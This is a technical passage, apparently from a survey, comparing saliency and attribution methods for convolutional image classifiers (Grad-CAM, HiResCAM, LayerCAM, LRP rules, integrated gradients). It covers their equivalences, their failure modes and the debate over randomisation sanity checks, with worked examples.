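Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need to rebuild anything. If a network has no single weight connecting a channel to the class, the gradient can supply one. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all positions of the feature map:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(i,j)}$$

This is a global channel weight: the whole map gets the same $\alpha_k$, whatever the gradient was at each position. The method then adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive part:

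$$M_{\text{Grad-CAM}}(i,j) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A_k(i,j)\Big)$$

Bilinear upsampling turns the result into a heatmap. For VGG-16, Selvaraju and colleagues use the feature maps just before the last pooling layer, where the grid still has 14×14 cells. Any differentiable output can replace $S_c$, including a word in a generated caption.

On ImageNet, Grad-CAM on the unmodified VGG-16 had a top-1 localisation error of 56.5%, compared with 57.2% for CAM on the rebuilt VGG. CAM had a slightly lower top-5 error, at 45.1% compared with 46.4%. The two methods localise about equally well, but Grad-CAM has the advantage of explaining an existing classifier without modifying it.

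The final ReLU has a large effect on these scores. Selvaraju and colleagues argue that negative values probably belong to other classes, and removing the ReLU raised the top-1 localisation error from 59.7% to 75.0% in a slightly different test. That result is a good reason to keep the ReLU for drawing boxes, but a weak one for explaining decisions, because evidence against "boat" is part of how the network reached its score. In the same test, taking the absolute value of each gradient lowered the error slightly, to 58.2%, even though it erases the difference between channels that raise the score and channels that lower it. Captum, a Python library of attribution methods, omits the ReLU by default and returns a signed map. The equality with LRP also applies to the signed map.

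### Keeping the gradient at each position

The averaging step is optional. Without it, each activation is multiplied by its own gradient, which gives the hidden-layer form of Gradient × Input. Draelos and Carin (2020) called this formula HiResCAM in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. Rebuffi and colleagues call it "linear approximation", and Rao and colleagues point out that it has also appeared as DetGrad-CAM. The name "HiResCAM" may mislead, since its map has exactly as many cells as a Grad-CAM map from the same layer, though it preserves differences between positions that averaging would blur.

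Draelos and Carin's main argument for HiResCAM concerns networks in which a single dense layer directly follows the last grid, without pooling. This layer has a separate weight for every channel at every position, so the class score is a bias plus the sum of all weights times activations. HiResCAM displays these products, summed over channels. Draelos and Carin conclude that it highlights exactly the locations that increase the class score. A location here is a cell of the grid, and the proof does not cover how the layers below made that cell active. They offer no such guarantee for heads with several layers.

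LayerCAM changes one more thing. It also multiplies each activation by its own gradient, but first sets the negative gradients to zero:

$$M_{\text{LayerCAM}}(i,j) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k A_k(i,j)\, \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(i,j)}\Big)\Big)$$

After a ReLU the activations are never negative, so the outer ReLU has no effect. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues designed *LayerCAM* to produce usable maps at several layers, which they then merge. *Few-Shot Hyperspectral Aphid Detection via FastGAN Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) credits it with higher resolution than Grad-CAM because it weights each position separately and combines layers. Only combining layers can add cells, since on a 7×7 grid LayerCAM produces 49 values, as the other methods do.

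The order of the ReLU and the sum over channels also matters. The PyPI page for *grad cam*, a Python package for such maps, lists GradCAMElementWise, which multiplies activations by gradients and applies the ReLU before summing over channels. For non-negative activations, this is equivalent to the LayerCAM formula. HiResCAM followed by a ReLU is different because it sums over channels first, so positive and negative contributions within a cell can cancel before the ReLU removes negative values.

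### Four methods, one map

Suppose the stopping layer is the last grid, and only global average pooling and one linear layer lie above it. Each activation then affects the score through a single weight, and its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(i,j)} = \frac{w_k}{Z}$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the position $(i,j)$, so each channel's gradient is the same at every position and averaging leaves it unchanged. Therefore $\alpha_k = w_k/Z$, and Grad-CAM before its ReLU equals activation times gradient.

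With a linear head, the gradient is also constant along the path that integrated gradients follow. If the baseline sets all activations to zero, the method therefore multiplies each activation by $w_k/Z$. A black image usually doesn't produce all-zero activations at the grid, because biases in the lower layers can still activate channels. A baseline with activations $A'_k$ would give $\sum_k w_k (A_k - A'_k)/Z$ instead.

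LRP-0 gets to the same place in two steps. Write $F_k$ for the mean of feature map $k$. It contributes $w_k F_k$ to the score, and the relevance of the output is the score itself, so the denominator cancels:

$$R(F_k) = \frac{w_k F_k}{S_c}\, S_c = w_k F_k$$

Each cell contributes $A_k(i,j)/Z$ to the mean $F_k$, and its share of the relevance is

$$R_k(i,j) = \frac{A_k(i,j)/Z}{F_k}\, w_k F_k = \frac{w_k A_k(i,j)}{Z}$$

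Adding up the channels gives the common result of all four methods:

$$M(i,j) = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_k w_k A_k(i,j)$$

This is also the CAM map divided by $Z$. Dividing by $Z$ makes the values add up to the class score, but it doesn't change a heatmap that software rescales to its own maximum.

Two feature maps of 2×2 cells are enough to check this by hand:

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

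Let their weights be 1 and −0.5. Both maps have a mean of 1, so the score is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. The gradient is 0.25 everywhere on the first map and −0.125 everywhere on the second. Multiplying and adding gives

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.25 \\ -0.25 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

LRP-0 first assigns a relevance of 1 to the mean of the first map and −0.5 to the mean of the second. It then assigns the 1 to the only active cell of the first map and splits the −0.5 between the two active cells of the second. The table also includes four procedures that treat negative contributions differently.

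| Method | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM before its ReLU, activation × gradient, integrated gradients from zero, LRP-0 | 1.00 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Grad-CAM after its ReLU | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| LayerCAM | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 0.67 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0 | 0.50 |
| z-plus | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

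The z-plus rule puts the whole score on the top-left cell. After rescaling, the z-plus, LayerCAM and ordinary Grad-CAM maps look identical in this example, with one bright cell and three dark ones. The methods can differ when positive and negative channels are active in the same cell. If the second map also had a 2 in the top-left corner, activation times gradient would give that cell 0.75, while LayerCAM would still give it 1.

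For the linear head, setting the top-left activation to zero lowers the score from 0.5 to −0.5, a drop of 1, which matches the value the four methods assign to that cell. Ancona and colleagues prove that for any linear model, the gradient-based methods they study give the same attributions, and the attributions of any group of inputs add up to the change in the output when the whole group is set to zero. In practice, they also found that all the methods agreed on a very shallow network that judged film reviews, apparently because each word contributed almost independently of the others.

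ResNets and GoogLeNet have heads of this kind. Draelos and Carin had to replace the average pooling in a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 with a dense layer before comparing HiResCAM with Grad-CAM, because the two methods would have produced the same maps with the original heads.

### LRP-0 as Gradient × Input

In a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, LRP-0 equals Gradient × Input at every layer, not just the last grid. Ancona and colleagues prove this one layer at a time, working downwards, and credit earlier proofs from 2016.

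At the output, the relevance is the score and the derivative of the score with respect to itself is 1, so the claim holds there. Now suppose it holds for the neurons $j$ of some layer, so that $R_j = a_j\, \partial S_c / \partial a_j$. Inserting this into the LRP-0 rule gives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, a_j \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a_j} = a_i \sum_j w_{ij}\, \frac{a_j}{z_j}\, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a_j}$$

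The ratio $a_j / z_j$ is the output of the ReLU divided by its input. It is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it isn't, which is also the derivative of the ReLU. The last sum is therefore the ordinary chain rule for $\partial S_c / \partial a_i$, and

$$R_i = a_i\, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a_i}$$

This holds for the dense layer in the earlier worked example. Its third input had an activation of 1 and a gradient of $3 \times (-2) + 1.5 \times 3 = -1.5$. Their product is −1.5, which equals the relevance LRP-0 assigned to it.

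The proof requires that the rule include the bias in $z_j$, that $\varepsilon$ be small enough to ignore, and that the propagation start from the same output that the gradient differentiates. Max pooling preserves the equality if all relevance goes to the largest input, because the gradient goes there too. Skip connections also preserve it if LRP splits their relevance in proportion to the signed inputs. The absolute-value split from Otsuki and colleagues breaks the equality whenever the two inputs have opposite signs.

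For other nonlinearities, LRP-0 replaces the derivative with the ratio of output to input. For tanh at an input of 2, the ratio is 0.48 and the derivative is 0.07. This ratio is the average slope between 0 and the input, which is arguably more useful than the slope at one point. For a sigmoid, the ratio can become very large near zero, where the output is about 0.5. At an input of 0.01, the ratio is about 50, while the derivative is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP with the epsilon rule gave no meaningful maps for networks of sigmoids because the attribution was concentrated on a few inputs.

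This result means that LRP-0 needs no separate implementation for a ReLU network. Any deep learning library can compute the gradient at the stopping layer, and multiplying it by that layer's activations gives the LRP-0 scores. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) recommends this method because it involves no division and so needs no $\varepsilon$ to keep denominators away from zero. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) used $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for a small ReLU network trained on the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model of chaotic convection. The resulting scores resembled Gradient × Input but were smoother.

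The other LRP rules fit the same scheme. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) describes LRP as a chain rule with modified derivatives, so the choice of rule determines how far the result departs from the true gradient. For an active neuron $j$, the z-plus rule replaces $w_{ij}$ with $w_{ij}^+ a_j / p_j$, where $p_j$ is the sum of the neuron's positive contributions. In the 2×2 example, the positive contribution to the output is 1 and the score is 0.5, so z-plus halves the weight of the first channel and removes the second.

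LRP-0 also inherits the weaknesses of Gradient × Input, such as always giving zero relevance to an activation of zero. After a ReLU this is fairly natural because zero means the channel's pattern is absent. At the pixels, zero usually means the average colour of the training images, and there is no obvious reason why a pixel of that colour should never count. The same formula can therefore produce maps that differ considerably in how well they explain a decision, depending on the layer where it is applied.

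### What breaks the equality

Since LRP-0 is activation times gradient throughout a ReLU network, its difference from unrectified Grad-CAM comes down to the averaging step:

$$M_{\text{LRP-0}}(i,j) - M_{\text{Grad-CAM}}(i,j) = \sum_k A_k(i,j)\, \big( g_k(i,j) - \alpha_k \big)$$

Here $g_k(i,j)$ is the gradient at that position and $\alpha_k$ is its average over positions. The difference is zero if the gradient is constant across each feature map. Otherwise even the totals usually differ, by $Z$ times the covariance between activation and gradient, summed over channels. Grad-CAM therefore omits the most relevance when a channel is active in exactly the places where the network uses it.

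A dense layer placed directly on the grid gives each position its own weight. Suppose a 2×2 feature map has a 4 in the top-left and bottom-right cells, with weights of 0.5 and −0.25 there and zero elsewhere. The score is $2 - 1 = 1$. Activation times gradient, integrated gradients and LRP-0 all give the two cells 2 and −1. Grad-CAM averages the four weights to 0.0625 and gives both cells 0.25, even though the bottom-right cell lowered the score. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) note in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* that most other CAM variants also use global channel weights, with HiResCAM as the exception in their list.

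With several dense layers above the grid, as in VGG, the gradient also depends on which neurons are active. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive the Grad-CAM weight for such a head. It is the sum of the products of the weights along every path through active neurons, starting from all positions, divided by the size of the map. Integrated gradients can now also disagree with LRP-0, because neurons may switch on or off between the baseline and the actual activations. This can happen only if the head has biases. Without biases, multiplying all activations by a positive number multiplies every later neuron by the same number, so the set of active neurons never changes. The function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ from the first section has biases, and at $x = 2$ integrated gradients assign $x$ a relevance of 1, while LRP-0 assigns it 0.

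The table applies to ReLU networks, with a zero baseline for integrated gradients and no ReLU at the end of Grad-CAM.

| Layers above the stopping layer | Maps that always agree |
|---|---|
| Average pooling and one linear layer | All four |
| One dense layer with a weight for each position | LRP-0, activation × gradient, integrated gradients |
| Several layers without biases | LRP-0, activation × gradient, integrated gradients |
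| Several layers with biases | LRP-0, activation × gradient |

Moving the stopping layer down has the same effect as adding layers to the head. Even in a ResNet, the gradient one block below the last grid varies with position, so Grad-CAM differs from the other methods there. Selvaraju and colleagues found that its localisation got steadily worse at lower layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet, which they attributed to those layers' small receptive fields and local features. Rebuffi and colleagues also attribute the decline to Grad-CAM's averaging of the gradient over positions, which removes much of the class information the gradient still contains at those layers.

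Whether Grad-CAM equals LRP-0 can depend on which side of a ReLU the feature maps are taken from. In DenseNets, a batch normalisation and a ReLU separate the last convolution from the pooling. Suppose one channel has the values 4, −4, −4 and −4 before that ReLU, and its weight is 1. The gradient is 0.25 at the first cell and zero at the others, so LRP-0 gives the cells 1, 0, 0 and 0. Grad-CAM multiplies all four values by the average gradient of 0.0625 and gives 0.25, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. After the ReLU, both methods give 1, 0, 0 and 0.

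Biases can also make versions of LRP differ from each other. When the linear head has a bias $b$, the four maps still agree, but they add up to $S_c - b$ instead of $S_c$. Some versions of LRP leave the bias out of the denominator, which multiplies the whole map by $S_c / (S_c - b)$. This is usually harmless for a heatmap, but a negative factor changes the sign of every cell. In the 2×2 example, a head bias of −0.6 would make the score −0.1 and the factor −0.2.

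After training, batch normalisation multiplies each channel by one constant and adds another. Under LRP-0, merging these constants into the preceding convolution gives the same result as treating them as a separate layer, provided the added constant receives its share of relevance. Suppose the convolution outputs 1 and the normalisation adds 3. The convolution's inputs should then get a quarter of the neuron's relevance, but software that passes relevance through the normalisation unchanged would give them all of it. Rules that favour positive contributions are more sensitive to whether the layers are merged, because a negative multiplier turns positive contributions into negative ones. Rao and colleagues warn that such rules can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function.

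The methods can also give different maps depending on whether they explain the logit or the softmax probability. Starting LRP from the probability instead of the logit only rescales its map. For Grad-CAM, the gradient of the probability involves the weights of every class, so the map shows what favours "boat" over the other classes.

### What a comparison of LRP with Grad-CAM compares

Papers that compare LRP with Grad-CAM usually run LRP to the pixels, with rules that favour positive contributions, and compute Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer. Even leaving aside the rounding, the ResNet-50 test by Otsuki and colleagues, for example, changed both the rule and the stopping layer, so the difference in scores doesn't show how much each change contributed.

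To see the effect of the propagation rule, one can stop at the last grid, as Grad-CAM does, and replace LRP-0 with z-plus. To see what the lower layers add, one can keep LRP-0 and move the stopping layer down, comparing the result with activation times gradient to check the software.

On VGG-16, the LRP-CAM variant from Kohlbrenner and colleagues is a fair counterpart to Grad-CAM. It applies LRP-0 to the dense layers, so it is the same as HiResCAM at the last grid. Any difference between their heatmaps arises below that grid, where LRP-CAM uses the flat rule and HiResCAM upsamples. Their grid values can differ from those of signed Grad-CAM only because Grad-CAM averages the gradient.

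## Errors in the layers that are explained

An attribution can be wrong at the stopping layer, before any upsampling. If a method credits the wrong cell of a 14×14 grid, interpolation only smooths the mistake, and a finer grid only outlines it more sharply. Grad-CAM can make this mistake because it averages gradients, and LRP can make it because several of its rules leave out negative contributions. Unaveraged gradients avoid both problems, but they get noisier as the backward pass gets longer.

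### One weight for two places

Grad-CAM can give credit to cells that don't affect the class score, because it averages the gradient over each channel. Suppose a channel has an activation of 2 at the top of the image and 2 at the bottom, and the head uses only the top cell, with a weight of 1. The class score is 2 and the gradient is [1, 0], so activation times gradient gives [2, 0]. This is correct, since setting the bottom activation to zero wouldn't change the score. Grad-CAM averages the gradient to 0.5 and gives [1, 1], so the bottom cell gets half of the credit.

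A more accurate estimate of the channel's importance doesn't fix the error, which comes from using one global channel weight for both positions. Ablation-CAM sets the whole channel to zero and uses the relative drop in the score as the weight. Here the score drops by 100%, so the weight is 1. This is right for the channel as a whole, but multiplying both activations by 1 gives [2, 2], which looks the same as [1, 1] as a heatmap.

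Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that Grad-CAM can make this error over half of an image. Their network has one convolutional layer with $V$ filters, a ReLU, max pooling and one linear layer with a separate weight for each channel and position. They set the linear weights for the lower half of the grid to zero and draw all the other weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$. With more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM score at position $(i,j)$ satisfies

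$$\mathbb{E}\big[M(i,j)\big] \ge \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}} \sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\; \frac{\tau^2}{hw}\, \lVert m \rVert_2$$

Here $h \times w$ is the size of the feature maps, $h' \times w'$ is their size after pooling, and $m$ is the image patch under the cell. The bound is the same in both halves of the image, and it is positive wherever the patch isn't completely black. Grad-CAM is therefore expected to highlight any area with some activity, even in the half that can't affect the score.

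The result depends on Grad-CAM's final ReLU. In this network the channel weights are random and as likely to be negative as positive, so the weighted sum is zero on average. The ReLU sets negative sums to zero, which makes the average positive. Without it, the expected score in the unused half would be zero, but a particular network would still give nonzero scores there, whereas HiResCAM would give exactly zero.

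Taimeskhanov and colleagues justify using a single linear layer by saying that this design has been dominant since ResNet. But a ResNet averages each feature map before that layer, so it can't use one half of the last grid and ignore the other. A single weight per feature map is therefore exact for a ResNet. The theorem is more relevant to networks like VGG, where dense layers with position-specific weights follow the grid.

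### A trained network with a dead zone

The theorem covers only untrained networks, so Taimeskhanov and colleagues also trained a variant of VGG-16 on ImageNet that can't use the bottom of the image. They removed the last pooling layer, which leaves a 14×14 grid, and masked the lowest nine rows of the grid by fixing all their weights to the first dense layer at zero. The upper five rows have wide receptive fields that extend downwards, so only the lowest 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows (24%) have no influence, even though nine of the 14 grid rows are masked. The network's top-5 accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 90.4% without the mask, so it is still a realistic classifier.

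They tested it on two sets of 100 pictures, each with one animal in the dead zone and another of the same class above it. For STACK-MIX, they joined the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another. For STACK-GEN, they used an image generator to draw one animal stacked on top of another, then cropped the results. They scored each upsampled map $\Lambda$ by

$$\mu(\Lambda) = \frac{\lVert \Lambda_{\text{dead zone}} \rVert_2}{\lVert \Lambda \rVert_2}$$

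where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared values. The table gives the average of $\mu$ times 100, and lower is better.

| Method | How it weights a channel | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGradCAM | Average gradient, weighted by activation | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Average of positive gradients, rescaled with higher derivatives | 28.8 | 28.5 |
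| Ablation-CAM | Drop in the score without the channel | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Score-CAM | Score of the image masked with the feature map | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Opti-CAM | Weights optimised to raise the score of the masked image | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| EigenCAM | Main component of the activations, for no particular class | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | Separate gradient at each position | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The norm squares each value, so these scores aren't shares of the attribution. A score of 22.7 means that the dead zone contains about 5% of the map's total squared value. A uniform map would score 49, because the dead zone covers 24% of the map. Grad-CAM's error is therefore moderate on average, but it varies a lot between images, with a standard deviation of 13.4 on STACK-MIX. EigenCAM does about as badly as a uniform map. Grad-CAM also credited disconnected parts of the input in a test by Rao and colleagues,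 so the problem isn't specific to this network.

HiResCAM scores zero because it doesn't average the gradient, which is zero wherever the dense layer's weights are zero. But its maps are blank over the lowest 61% of the image, which is much larger than the dead zone. The blank pixels outside the dead zone can still affect the score through cells higher up. HiResCAM's scores are correct for the grid, but upsampling them to pixels introduces the error.

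### Leaving out inhibition

LRP-0 doesn't have the global-weight problem, since it equals activation times gradient in a ReLU network. The z-plus rule has a different problem because it drops negative weights. If a "cat" output and a "dog" output both have positive weights for fur and differ mainly in their negative weights, the two classes would get nearly the same map.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, argue that stacking such rules makes this much worse. One z-plus step multiplies the relevances by a matrix $Z_l^+$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the share of relevance that neuron $j$ passes to input $i$. A pass through $k$ layers multiplies these matrices together:

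$$C_k = Z_1^+ Z_2^+ \cdots Z_k^+$$

None of the entries are negative, and each column adds up to 1. Suppose every layer has two neurons and the matrix

$$Z^+ = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

If all the relevance starts at the first neuron, the inputs one layer down get 0.7 and 0.3. If it all starts at the second, they get 0.4 and 0.6. Each further layer cuts the difference between these two results by 70%. After five layers, the inputs get 0.572 and 0.428 in the first case and 0.570 and 0.430 in the second, so the map hardly depends on where the relevance started.

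Sixt and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a sequence of non-negative matrices approaches a limit, their product converges to a matrix of rank 1, which has the form $c\gamma^T$. The theorem excludes limits with a zero column or with two orthogonal columns. Multiplying a rank-1 matrix by any relevance vector $v$ gives

$$c\gamma^T v = (\gamma^T v)\, c$$

The result always points in the direction of $c$, and $v$ affects only its scale and sign. Software normalises heatmaps before drawing them, which removes the scale, so in a fully converged pass the upper layers could at most flip the sign of the map.

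Negative shares can prevent this. Suppose one neuron passes 1.5 times its relevance to the first input and −0.5 times to the second, and the other neuron does the reverse. The difference between the two starting points now doubles at every layer. Information about the class survives, but small differences also grow, which may partly explain why LRP-0 maps are noisy.

The theorem is about infinite products, so it doesn't show how closely relevance vectors converge in real networks. Sixt and colleagues measured this on 200 images per network, using VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network. They started the backward pass from two random relevance vectors and compared the results by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The similarity reached at least 0.99 for the z-plus rule and most of the other modified backward passes they tested. In the six-layer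 network, the median for z-plus was above 0.999999. The alpha-beta rule also converged at the common setting of $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$. It converged less on VGG-16 at $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 4$, but large values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ give noisy maps.

LRP-0 and DeepLIFT did not converge. DeepLIFT propagates differences from a reference input and lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged. This is good evidence that the interaction preserves the information from the upper layers.

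They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images, to compare the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. The converging methods scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

### The dispute over randomisation tests

Much of this debate concerns a test that Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018. The test replaces a network's trained parameters with random ones, layer by layer from the top, and checks whether the heatmap changes. A map that stays the same as the classifier's parameters are randomised can't be a good explanation of the classifier. Sixt and colleagues found that z-plus maps on VGG-16 stayed similar even after they randomised convolutional layers.

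Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), a group that includes most of LRP's original authors, replied in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They compared the randomisation test with an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks. The occlusion test replaces the 30 highest-scoring patches of an image with blurred copies and measures how far the prediction falls. On the occlusion test, several LRP variants clearly beat the gradient, Gradient × Input and integrated gradients. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that drops negative values at each ReLU, also clearly beat them, although it does badly in the randomisation test.

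One of several reasons given for this disagreement is that SSIM depends on the covariance between two maps, so unrelated noise gets an almost perfect score. A method that drew random dots would pass easily, and noisy gradient maps benefit from the same effect.

Randomising from the top also leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the lake should stay irrelevant even when the layers above are randomised. Large activations are also likely to remain important. Suppose two groups contain the same number of activations, but every value in one is at least ten times as large as any value in the other. When the group with larger values contributes positively to a neuron with random weights, the other group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more. In a ResNet, skip connections preserve even more of the original signal. Binder and colleagues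 randomised one convolution near the top of a ResNet-34 and found that the new logits still correlated strongly with the old ones, so a faithful map should not change much either.

Binder and colleagues accept that randomising a network should affect its explanations. They object to ranking methods by how much the explanations change, and would use the randomisation test only to check whether there is any effect.

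These are strong arguments against the ranking, but they don't answer much of the case against z-plus. The comparison between two classes uses the trained network, so preserved activations can't explain why both classes get the same map. The cosine test doesn't use SSIM. The occlusion results aren't conclusive either, because most ImageNet pictures show a single main object. A map that highlights this object for every class can still find the pixels whose removal lowers the score, but it would be poor at showing why the network chose "cat" over "dog".

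Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) offer a third explanation in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They argue that filtering out negative signals makes the backward pass reproduce the input image. They prove that, in a random network with one very wide hidden layer, the resulting map approximates the input. Random weights don't disrupt this process, so the map persists when the weights are randomised.

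They tested this against the other two accounts on VGG-16. Setting most of the upper weights to zero damaged the maps much more than randomising them, which they count as evidence against Sixt and colleagues. However, removing so many weights could produce the zero or orthogonal columns that the theorem excludes, so both accounts may be compatible with the result. They also started the backward pass from either the largest 10% or the smallest 10% of the nonzero activations in a layer. Both gave the same map from the higher layers, but clearly different maps from the lowest layers. The match in the higher layers counts against the idea that large activations explain the insensitivity, and would be expected from convergence.

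### Stopping before the maps converge

Relevance vectors take several layers to converge, so stopping the propagation early can prevent convergence. Sixt and colleagues examined the combination that Kohlbrenner and colleagues recommend, which uses LRP-0 in the dense layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, the relevance vectors didn't converge in the dense layers and began to do so only in the convolutional layers, which an attribution that stops at the last grid never reaches. A ResNet has so few layers above the last grid that the vectors can hardly converge there even under the z-plus rule, though that rule still drops the negative class weights.

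Stopping the propagation early gives less protection on VGG-16 if the z-plus rule is also applied to the three dense layers. Convergence is faster in dense layers than in convolutions because every neuron connects to every input. Contrastive excitation backpropagation adds negative entries only in the final dense layer, so Sixt and colleagues argue that its maps would become insensitive to the class again if the network had more dense layers.

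The consequences for full propagation are more serious. With the combined rules on VGG-16, randomising the upper layers changed the brightness of each area of the map but left the structure within each area much the same. The pixel-level map seems to be roughly a coarse, class-specific map multiplied by fine detail that doesn't depend on the class. If so, the extra detail can show which edges activated a feature, but not which of them raised the score for "cat" relative to "dog".

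The combined rules help even less on ResNet-50. The grids in its last layers have only 7×7 cells, so a few 3×3 convolutions connect cells across most of the image. The maps then converge as a whole, not just within small areas.

### Different maps for the same function

An attribution method is implementation invariant if it gives the same map for any two networks that compute the same function. The gradient has this property because it depends only on the function. LRP generally doesn't, and Rao and colleagues show that the difference can be extreme.

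The construction starts with a network in which part of the last grid has no connection to the class score. It inserts a linear layer between this grid and the first classification layer. Most of the new layer copies the existing signals, but it also has two extra neurons. One sums the activations from the disconnected region, and the other computes the negative of that sum. Both feed into the next layer with equal weights, so their contributions cancel and the network's output stays the same as before.

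Suppose the connected region contributes 4 to a neuron and the new neurons contribute 12 and −12, so the neuron's value is still 4. If its relevance is also 4, LRP-0 assigns 4 to the connected region and a total of 0 to the disconnected region, because 12 and −12 cancel. The z-plus rule leaves out the −12 and splits the relevance in proportion to 4 and 12. The connected region then gets 1 and the disconnected region gets 3, even though the disconnected region can't affect the score. Rao and colleagues found that this change moved almost all of the relevance to disconnected images on VGG-19.

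Stopping the propagation early doesn't help, because the added layer sits between the last grid and the output. Nobody would train a network with such a layer, so the example doesn't show how large the error is in practice. But positive and negative contributions partly cancel in ordinary networks too, and the z-plus rule ignores that cancellation.

Recent theoretical work doesn't remove this problem. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026) derives LRP-0, z-plus and the alpha-beta rule from a single optimisation problem. Each rule conserves relevance while staying as close as possible to a reference pattern of contributions, which for LRP-0 is the signed contributions from the forward pass. The derivation gives the rules a common justification, but someone still has to choose the reference, and being optimal for its own reference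 doesn't make a z-plus map more faithful.

Gibaru and Nyiri's experiments also show that a good choice for one network can fail on another. In ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional classifier, hidden activations can be negative. On this network, the z-plus rule lost part of the output, and LRP-0 no longer equalled Gradient × Input. The rule with the best faithfulness score gave positive contributions more weight, relative to negative ones, in more active neurons. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that many attribution failures come from choices that papers don't state. A paper using LRP would at least need to report the rule for each layer and how the software treats batch normalisation.

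### Gradient noise grows with depth

Gradient × Input keeps negative contributions and is implementation invariant, but it depends on a gradient that can change abruptly between nearly identical images. The gradient changes each time a ReLU switches on or off, and a deep network contains many ReLUs.

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) took untrained networks with a single number as input and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. Neighbouring inputs had similar gradients when the network had one hidden layer, but with 24 layers the gradients looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

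Their analysis assumes that a typical input activates half of the neurons in each layer, and that a quarter are active for both of two given inputs. Half of the neurons that are active for one input are therefore also active for the other. A path through the network counts towards both gradients only if all its neurons are active for both inputs, so the share of common paths halves with each layer. For a neuron $L$ layers below the output, the correlation between the two gradients is

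$$\rho = \frac{1}{2^L}$$

The correlation is 0.125 for three layers and about 0.000015 for sixteen. Skip connections slow the decline to $(3/4)^L$. With batch normalisation as well, the correlation falls roughly as $1/(\beta\sqrt{L})$, where $\beta$ scales the output of each block. At $\beta = 1$, the correlation in a 100-layer ResNet is about 0.1.

Balduzzi and colleagues studied shattering because of its effect on training, and their results apply to fully connected networks that have not yet been trained. They expect training to reduce the shattering, so the exact numbers don't carry over to a trained classifier. Shattering could still plausibly make gradients less useful for attribution. The gradient is the correct slope at the given image, but if that slope holds only for tiny changes, it reveals little about how the classifier's output would change if the whole boat were removed.

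A short backward pass avoids most of this. Between the last grid of a ResNet and a class score, the gradient is $w_k/Z$ for every image, so it can't shatter. In VGG-16, the gradient at the last grid passes through three dense layers, while the gradient at the pixels passes through all sixteen weight layers. This is a good reason to expect Gradient × Input to work better at a late layer than at the input, apart from any difference in what the two layers represent.

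LRP users usually counter this noise with the gamma rule in the lower layers and either the gamma or the epsilon rule in the higher layers, as *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) describes. Gibaru and Nyiri measured the effect on VGG-16 using a perturbation with a standard deviation of 0.00001. The perturbation changed the LRP-0 map by 1.5% and the maps from the other rules by 0.06% to 0.11%.

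The epsilon rule seems to reduce the map's sensitivity to small input changes much less than the gamma rule does. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), the average sensitivity was 1.07 for the plain gradient, about 0.97 for LRP with the epsilon rule, and between 0.49 and 0.58 for LRP with the gamma rule in the middle layers. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, reached 0.60 with 50 copies.

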